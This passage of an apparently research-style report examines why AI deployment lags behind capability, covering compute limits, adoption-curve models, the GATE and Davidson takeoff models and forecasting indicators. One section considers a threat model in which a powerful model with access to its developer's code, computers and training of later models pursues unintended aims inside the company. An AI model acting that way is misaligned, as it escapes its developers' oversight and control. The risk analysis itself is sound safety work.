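With the same chips, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast to double or triple the rate at which they find new methods. Easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra estimates that researchers today need to work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as fast.

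If Cotra is right, researchers must work ten times as fast to make overall progress twice as fast. That is remarkable progress, but the need for such a large speedup also shows that chips already hold research back. Doubling the speed of finding methods again would require researchers to work four times as fast as now, or twice as fast with twice as many chips for experiments.

Thomas Kwa analysed in July 2026 how Amdahl's law also applies to researchers' working time. If half of that time goes on work other than coding, even instant coding can at most double their output.

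The most capable models also use a lot of computing power. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a leading benchmark. It wrote almost four times as much text as the typical competing model.

Most of the money for chips has to come from customers or investors, and so far there has been plenty. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. If slow adoption reduced that growth, it would eventually slow the companies' internal research too. But investors can fund research for years before customers do, so slow adoption could take a long time to have much effect on it.

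AI companies also need governments to let them continue. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei himself called on the industry to slow down. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Leicht's argument that rapid progress provokes resistance applies here too, although the public may react slowly to research it can't see. Governments could stop internal research more easily than ordinary use of AI, since only a few companies have enough chips to do that research.

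### Could people lose control before AI spreads widely?

METR argued in January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before their public release, and that testing them just before release is therefore not enough. An AI company might give a powerful model access to its code, its computers and the training of later models. If that model pursued aims its developers didn't intend, the problem could begin while AI still assisted only 6.3% of American work hours.

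Many obstacles to deployment would then be irrelevant, because an insurer's slow approval process or a rule that doctors must read scans does not affect what happens inside an AI company. Only obstacles that affect the company itself would still matter: the supply of chips and power, laws on frontier developers, its own security and monitoring, and any decision by its leaders or a government to stop. Even these might prevent harm only if people recognised the problem in time.

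Slow deployment could still reduce the danger. If AI didn't run power grids, factories or armies, an uncontrolled system would depend more on people to act in the physical world. But slow deployment would also give the public less experience of AI's faults before models became more capable. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

METR agrees that Anthropic's July 2026 models posed a low catastrophic risk from automated research. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

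### Which obstacles would greater capability shorten?

The effects below are judgements from the evidence so far, and several could change if AI became able to do most physical work.

| Obstacle | Effect of greater capability | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting AI to old software | Shortens | AI can write and test most of the code |
| Organising scattered records | Shortens | AI can read and sort files, though some knowledge was never written down |
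| Redesigning jobs | Shortens somewhat | AI can plan the changes, but managers and staff still have to agree to them |
| Preparing applications for approval | Shortens | Much of this is paperwork |
| Licences and required human decisions | Leaves | Only lawmakers, regulators or insurers can change the rules |
| Union contracts | Leaves | They run until they expire or both sides agree to change them |
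| Long safety trials | Leaves or lengthens | Some harms take years to appear, and frequent new models make old results less relevant |
| Liability | Could do either | Fewer mistakes reduce the cost, but companies may give AI riskier work |
| Chips | Lengthens at first | Demand can grow faster than factories, although efficiency gains may offset this |
| Power and construction | Leaves or lengthens | Equipment takes years to make, and more developers join the queue |
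| Public opposition | Probably lengthens | People may resist more if AI takes many jobs |

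## What would a better model of deployment lag include?

A better model would separately estimate when AI can do each kind of work, how long each sector takes to start using it, and how much computing power is available. It would then work out the effect on output and jobs. Adoption curves describe how use spreads but don't explain why it is slow. The best-known models of AI and economic growth describe AI's progress in detail but mostly leave out deployment.

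### Adoption curves

The logistic curve is the simplest S-shaped curve:

share using AI in year t = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling at which use levels off, t₀ is the year use reaches half of that ceiling, and k sets how fast use grows. Use takes 4.4/k years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. In the earlier insurance example, AI settled 10% of claims in year two, 50% in year five and 90% in year eight. These figures fit a logistic curve with L = 100%, t₀ = 5 and k = 0.73.

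In 1969 the marketing researcher Frank Bass published a model that gives a reason for the S-shape. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) writes it as

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of firms that have adopted the technology, and dF/dt is how fast that share is growing. Each year, a fraction p of the firms that haven't adopted yet do so on their own initiative, and a further fraction qF do so because others have. Across many past products, p has averaged about 0.03 and q about 0.38. At those rates, adoption among 1,000 insurers would start at about 30 firms a year. After about six and a half years, half would have adopted, and the other 500 would be adopting at a rate of 22% a year (0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5), or 110 firms a year.

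Neither curve represents specific obstacles. A forecaster who fits a low q can't tell whether the cause is a strict law, old software or a bad product, and so can't predict what would happen if a regulator changed the law. Both curves also usually count adopters, so an insurer that uses AI for one claim in a hundred counts as much as one that uses it for most claims.

ChatGPT use began growing faster in early 2026 across organisations that had bought it at different times. This looks more like the effect of a better product than of firms copying each other, which is the Bass model's explanation for accelerating adoption. Rapid improvement can also make firms wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can build AI into its operations now or hold off for something better. Waiting can be rational if the system it would install today couldn't easily use next year's models.

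A fixed ceiling is also a problem, because better AI can do more kinds of work. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* deals with this by adding three logistic curves, for older machine learning, generative AI and autonomous systems. That is more realistic, but the forecaster must estimate nine numbers instead of three, and some of them describe technology that hardly exists yet.

### GATE

*GATE* (2025) describes a model of AI and the world economy that Epoch AI released in March 2025. In the model, investment pays for chips and research, which increase "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. AI trained with more effective compute can do more tasks. This raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

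Once effective compute passes a threshold, the share of tasks that AI can do is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × n/Δ

Here f₀ is the share at the start, n is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute since the threshold, and Δ is the number needed to automate everything. If f₀ were zero and Δ were four, each tenfold increase would let AI do another 25% of tasks.

Most of the delay in GATE comes from the supply of computing. Building capacity faster costs disproportionately more, partly because a chip factory takes around two years to build. About 30% of the existing computing stock also wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Tasks that only people can do hold back output too. Users of the model must assume either that displaced workers move to other tasks at once or that they never work again.

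GATE has no step between AI being able to do a task and firms using it to do so. It models the economy as if a single planner ran it for the long-term benefit of consumers and used AI wherever the benefits exceeded the costs. This leaves out the work of connecting AI to old databases, obtaining licences and getting approval from county boards. The paper mentions rules against automating lawyers and judges as something to add later.

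The results show how much this leaves out. With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025). Actual investment in 2026 is about a twentieth of that. Epoch AI calls the result unrealistic and attributes it partly to the assumption that software can replace people at every task without robots. It also says that GATE's outputs are not its forecasts, and that the model is more useful for studying how investment, automation and growth affect each other than for its numbers.

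### Davidson's takeoff model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. It weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020.

Davidson's best guess is that automating every task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them, or four tenfold increases. In the simplest model, human effort alone might increase effective compute tenfold every two years, so going from 20% to full automation would take eight years. A fuller model, in which AI also speeds up research and economic growth, cuts this to five years. When Davidson ran the fuller model 10,000 times with varying assumptions, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

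Davidson's model includes some delay in its definition of what AI can do. It counts a task only if AI could "readily" do it, meaning that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they treated this as a priority. Beyond that, the model assumes no lag between developing AI and deploying it, so it leaves out delays caused by regulators, unions, and managers with more urgent things to do.

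Davidson acknowledges this and adjusted the results by judgement, which raised the 90th percentile from 12.5 years to 20 and left the median at about three. These figures still describe only what AI could do. The full *Takeoff speeds report* explains that AI's effects could arrive more slowly than its capabilities if regulations and safety concerns gave way over decades, or more suddenly if better AI faced shorter delays. Davidson expects little delay in AI research and chip production, which have fewer rules and no customers to win over.

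### A capability date for each kind of work

A better model would start by estimating when AI can do each kind of work as cheaply and reliably as people, because a single date for all office work would be too late for programming and too early for much of the rest. According to Britain's AI Security Institute, AI already matches human experts in some areas where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and coding, but still struggles with other tasks needed to automate most cognitive work.

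Each date also needs a range, which can be very wide. In August 2026, Eli Lifland's median for the full automation of coding was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would happen by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070. He and his colleagues published these figures before METR's findings led them to bring their forecasts forward.

A forecast based only on the average date when AI masters some kind of work can be badly wrong. Suppose AI is equally likely to master the work today or in four years, and that firms hand over three-quarters of it within two years of that date. Two years from now, AI will be doing either 75% of the work or none of it, for an average of 37.5%. A forecaster who used the average date, two years from now, would predict 0%.

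### A lag for each sector

The next step is to estimate how long each sector takes to hand work over. A simple formula for AI's share of the work is

share = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

where t is the number of years since AI became capable of the work and m is the half-adoption time, in years. It works like radioactive decay: every m years, AI takes over half of the work that people are still doing.

The example below divides the work that AI can affect into three kinds. All the values are invented, and to keep the arithmetic simple, AI becomes capable of all three kinds on the same day.

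| Kind of work | Share of affected work | Half-adoption time | AI's share after 2 years | AI's share after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 20% | 1 year | 75% | 99.9% |
| General office work | 50% | 5 years | 24% | 75% |
| Licensed work | 30% | 10 years | 13% | 50% |
| All affected work | 100% | | 31% | 72% |

The overall figure after two years is 20% of 75, plus 50% of 24, plus 30% of 13. Software is a fifth of the work but accounts for nearly half of AI's use at that point. More than a quarter of the work would still be left in year ten, although extending the early trend in a straight line would have AI doing all of it by year seven.

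Averaging the lags before applying the formula would cause the opposite mistake. The average half-adoption time, weighted by the amount of work, is 5.7 years. Using that average in the formula gives 22% after two years instead of 31%, because it obscures the faster adoption in software.

The formula has one serious fault: it lacks the slow start of an S-curve. Adoption grows fastest on the first day, before most firms have run a pilot. With a half-adoption time of six and a half years, the formula gives 19% adoption after two years. The Bass curve with average values reaches the halfway point at the same time but gives only 8.5% after two years. A forecast should therefore use an S-shaped curve for each sector, or start counting from a later date.

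### Computing, opposition and help from AI

The supply of computing power limits how much work AI can do. If there is only enough for AI to do 25% of the affected work, AI's share can't exceed 25%, however keen firms are to use it. So each year the model should take either the share of work that firms are ready to hand over or the share that the available chips can handle, whichever is smaller.

Opposition and AI's own help with integration change the lags themselves:

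actual lag = basic lag × opposition factor × integration factor

An opposition factor of 1.5 lengthens the lag by half, and an integration factor of 0.5 halves it. The next table applies these invented factors to the example.

| Assumption | AI's share after 2 years |
|---|---|
| Basic lags | 31% |
| Basic lags, but computing for only 25% | 25% |
| Opposition lengthens the lags for office and licensed work by half | 26% |
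| AI's help halves all three lags | 47% |
| Both opposition and AI's help | 39% |
| AI's help, but computing for only 25% | 25% |

In the last row, faster integration has no effect because chips are the limit. The consultancy McKinsey similarly says that parts of the AI economy change at very different speeds, and that easing one constraint can expose another. The chip limit would rise every year as companies built more data centers, so it might matter for only a year or two.

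Halving every lag is a generous assumption about how much AI can speed up deployment. For example, the five-year lag for office work might consist of two years connecting software, two reorganising teams and one getting approval. If AI halves only the first part, the lag falls to four years, and AI's share of office work after two years is 29%, compared with 43% if the whole lag were halved. The lag for licensed work would probably shrink even less, since much of it depends on lawmakers.

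The lags can also change over time. The model can handle this by going year by year, multiplying the work still left to people by 2^(−1/m) with that year's value of m. It can then include Leicht's argument that rapid deployment provokes resistance. In the example, AI is doing 18% of the work after one year. If opposition begins only then, AI's share after two years is 29%, compared with 26% if it had begun at the start. A fuller version would make the opposition factor rise with use, but nobody yet has good data on how steeply it should rise.

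### From use to output and jobs

If half of all paid work is affected and AI does 31% of that half, AI does 15.5% of all paid work. The effect on output depends on how people use the time they save.

In Davidson's model, if AI does a share x of all tasks, output rises to at least 1/(1 − x) times its old level. This is because people move to the remaining tasks and get more of those done, while AI increases its work on the automated tasks to match. With x at 15.5%, the minimum gain is about 18%. Davidson's best guess allows for much larger gains than the minimum, with output multiplying by between two and eight if AI automates half of all tasks.

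Davidson treats 1/(1 − x) as the least that AI could achieve, whereas it was the most in the earlier example of a claim that still needed two hours of human work. This is because Davidson lets plentiful AI work partly make up for scarce human work. That is often impossible within a single process, since no amount of report writing replaces a visit to inspect a damaged car. It is more plausible across a whole economy, because customers can switch to things that AI makes cheaply. A cautious model would use 1/(1 − x) as an upper limit in the short run.

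Even an 18% gain may be too high an estimate. If people spend half of the time they save checking AI's work, the gain falls to about 8%. If displaced workers find no other work, and AI only matches what they used to produce, output doesn't rise at all.

A better model would forecast unemployment separately from AI use, because the same level of use could lead to no job losses or very large ones, depending on how much more customers buy. If customers buy 18% more, people work as many hours as before, but if they buy no more than before, hours fall by 15.5%.

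Output can also take years to respond to a new technology. Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, studied how personal computers affected productivity across industries after 1981. According to Fortune (2026), computers were a slight drag on productivity for the first four years, and significant gains appeared only after eight. The effect peaked in year 12, at about 0.6 percentage points. If AI followed the same timeline from ChatGPT's launch in 2022, significant gains would start around 2030 and peak around 2034.

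### How to estimate the lags

Past technologies suggest a rough starting estimate of years or decades, based on Comin and Hobijn's country lags and Peng's work on computers. But AI may be deployed faster, because firms already have much of what they need. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) notes that many businesses have already invested in data, computing power and cloud services, and that for many users generative AI is just a new app or a new feature in an old one. Factories in 1900, by contrast, had to buy almost everything new. Past technologies are therefore a better guide to how long firms will take to reorganise around AI than to how long they will take to install it.

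Surveys measure AI adoption directly, but they cover few years. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fitted a logistic curve to nine yearly figures for companies' use of AI, from 2017 to 2025, and got a growth rate, k, of 0.25. At that rate, adoption takes almost 18 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The fit was poor, and the survey covered all kinds of AI, so the paper instead assumes a k of 0.85 for agents in the leading regions, which shortens the time to about five years. Both values are defensible, and the choice between them affects the forecast more than almost anything else in it.

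A modeller also can't tell from one year's figures whether AI became capable early and faced long lags, or became capable later and faced shorter ones. In the invented example, AI became capable two years ago and does 31% of the work. If it had become capable only one year ago and all the lags were half as long, it would also do exactly 31%. After another year, the share would be 40% in the first case and 47% in the second. To distinguish the two cases sooner, the modeller needs tests of what AI could do at each date, as well as the surveys of use.

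Dated records are the best evidence for some kinds of delay. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* compiled 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and searched public sources for the reasons behind any delay. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Since the great majority of models reached Europe on time, any long lag there must mostly come after release. Building permits and FDA decisions can provide similar dates, but these records omit projects that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal.

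To measure delays inside firms, researchers would need the dates of the first pilot, the purchase and the start of routine use. They would also need to include firms that haven't yet reached routine use. Suppose ten insurers buy the same software in January 2025, and four reach routine use by January 2027, after an average of 15 months. That average understates the lag because it leaves out the six insurers that still haven't reached routine use after 24 months.

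### Counting one delay twice

A model that includes many obstacles can easily count the same delay more than once. The historical lags already include training, purchasing and legal review. If a forecaster takes a five-year lag from history and adds a year for legal review, the forecast for AI's share of office work after two years drops from 24% to 21% only because legal review is counted twice.

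Definitions can hide the overlap between two delays. Adding the two years that the invented insurer needed between a successful test and its first live claim to Davidson's date for when AI can "readily" do a task counts up to a year of engineering twice. Similarly, the eight years that Peng found before computers brought clear gains include the time firms took to buy them, so adding eight years to the end of an adoption curve would make the forecast far too slow.

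Forecasters also shouldn't add up steps that happen at the same time, such as constructing a data center and connecting it to the grid.

Limits can also overlap in a less obvious way, when one reduces demand for what another restricts. In the invented example, the shortage of computing alone lowers AI's share by six percentage points, and opposition alone lowers it by five. Together they lower it by six points, to 25%, rather than by eleven, because firms slowed by opposition don't want much more computing than is available. Adding up separate estimates of each obstacle's effect will usually exaggerate the total, so the safest approach is to put all the obstacles in one model and remove them one at a time.

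### Testing the model on 2026

Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no settled AGI forecasts to check its methods against, and they want independent groups to compare influential models with what happens. A model of deployment lag is easier to test, since AI has been in wide use for several years. A modeller could fit it to data up to the end of 2024, fix all its parameters, and then predict revenue, use and employment in 2026.

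Each prediction needs its own score. A model could get revenue right by expecting too many customers at too low a price, or get employment right because it wrongly expected nobody to use AI. It should also have to beat a simple extension of the trend:

- **Revenue.** The leading AI companies were earning about $6bn a year at the end of 2024, after growing 3.2-fold in a year. Two more years at that rate gives roughly $61bn. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100bn by July 2026, so there is plenty of room to do better.
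- **Use.** The figure to predict is the 6.3% of US work hours that AI assisted in the second quarter of 2026. The simple rival is a straight line through the survey's earlier results.
- **Employment.** US unemployment was about 4.1% at the end of 2024, and a forecast of no change would have missed the November 2026 figure by a tenth of a point. Almost no model could beat that, so success here would prove little.

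Comparing countries would provide a further test. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) estimated how much of each country's work AI could affect, and found that this alone explained 77% of the variation between countries in use of Claude, 81% in OpenAI's usage data and 61% in Microsoft's. A model that includes lags should explain more of the variation. Part of the relationship probably reflects wealth, because rich countries have more office work and can more easily afford AI.

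When a prediction fails, the modeller should rerun the model with the true capability dates. An error that disappears came from the model's forecast of AI progress, while one that remains came from its lags. After 2030, researchers will be able to use the same method to score the conditional forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected.

The model also must not be built from the same figures used to test it. Lifland and colleagues now use three methods to estimate when AI will take over coding, based on the length of tasks it can do, how much it speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. To their surprise, all three gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring. But a model that uses 2026 revenue to set its capability date can't then count 2026 revenue as a successful prediction. Even in an honest test on past data, the modeller already knows how 2026 turned out, so publishing predictions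 for 2028 now would be more convincing.

### Which indicators to watch

Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing concrete triggers in advance, and warn that yearly reviews will be too slow if AI develops quickly. The thresholds in this table are suggestions based on the evidence so far.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Would suggest a shorter lag | Would suggest a longer lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours that AI assists | 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026 | Above 12% by mid-2027 | Below 8% by mid-2027, although AI keeps improving on realistic work |
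| Time from purchase to routine use at large firms | No regular figures | Under 6 months | Still about 2 years, even with AI writing the connecting code |
| Rules that require a person | Medicare pays for a scan only if a physician does the final read | Medicare starts paying for scans that only software has read | More states require human decisions, as California does for health insurers |
| Model releases delayed or withheld in the EU | 11% from 2018 to May 2026 | Under 5% of new releases | Over 20% of new releases |
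| Shipments of Google's AI chips by their supplier, Broadcom | About 2m H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 | Continued rapid growth, with falling rental prices for chips | Flat shipments and rising rental prices |
| Data center projects stalled by opposition | 120 in the first half of 2026 | Most open close to their original dates | Most never open, and nothing replaces them |

Epoch AI's Broadcom figure was double that of the previous quarter. Much of the increase came from a switch to more powerful chips, so a single quarter can be misleading.

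Other indicators concern the capability date. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and for AI that does more than half the work of AI research. Either would be a reason to forecast an earlier capability date, but wouldn't show that insurers or hospitals had become quicker to use AI. If capability jumped and use didn't follow, the lag would be longer than the model assumed.

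The number of pilot projects is a poor indicator of deployment. As *Pilot Early, Commit Late* points out, a firm with many scattered pilots may be failing to commit, or it may be learning things that will still be useful when the next model arrives. A firm with one large system may be ahead, or it may be stuck with a design that can't take advantage of better AI. A more useful survey question would be how long the firm's last switch to a new model took.
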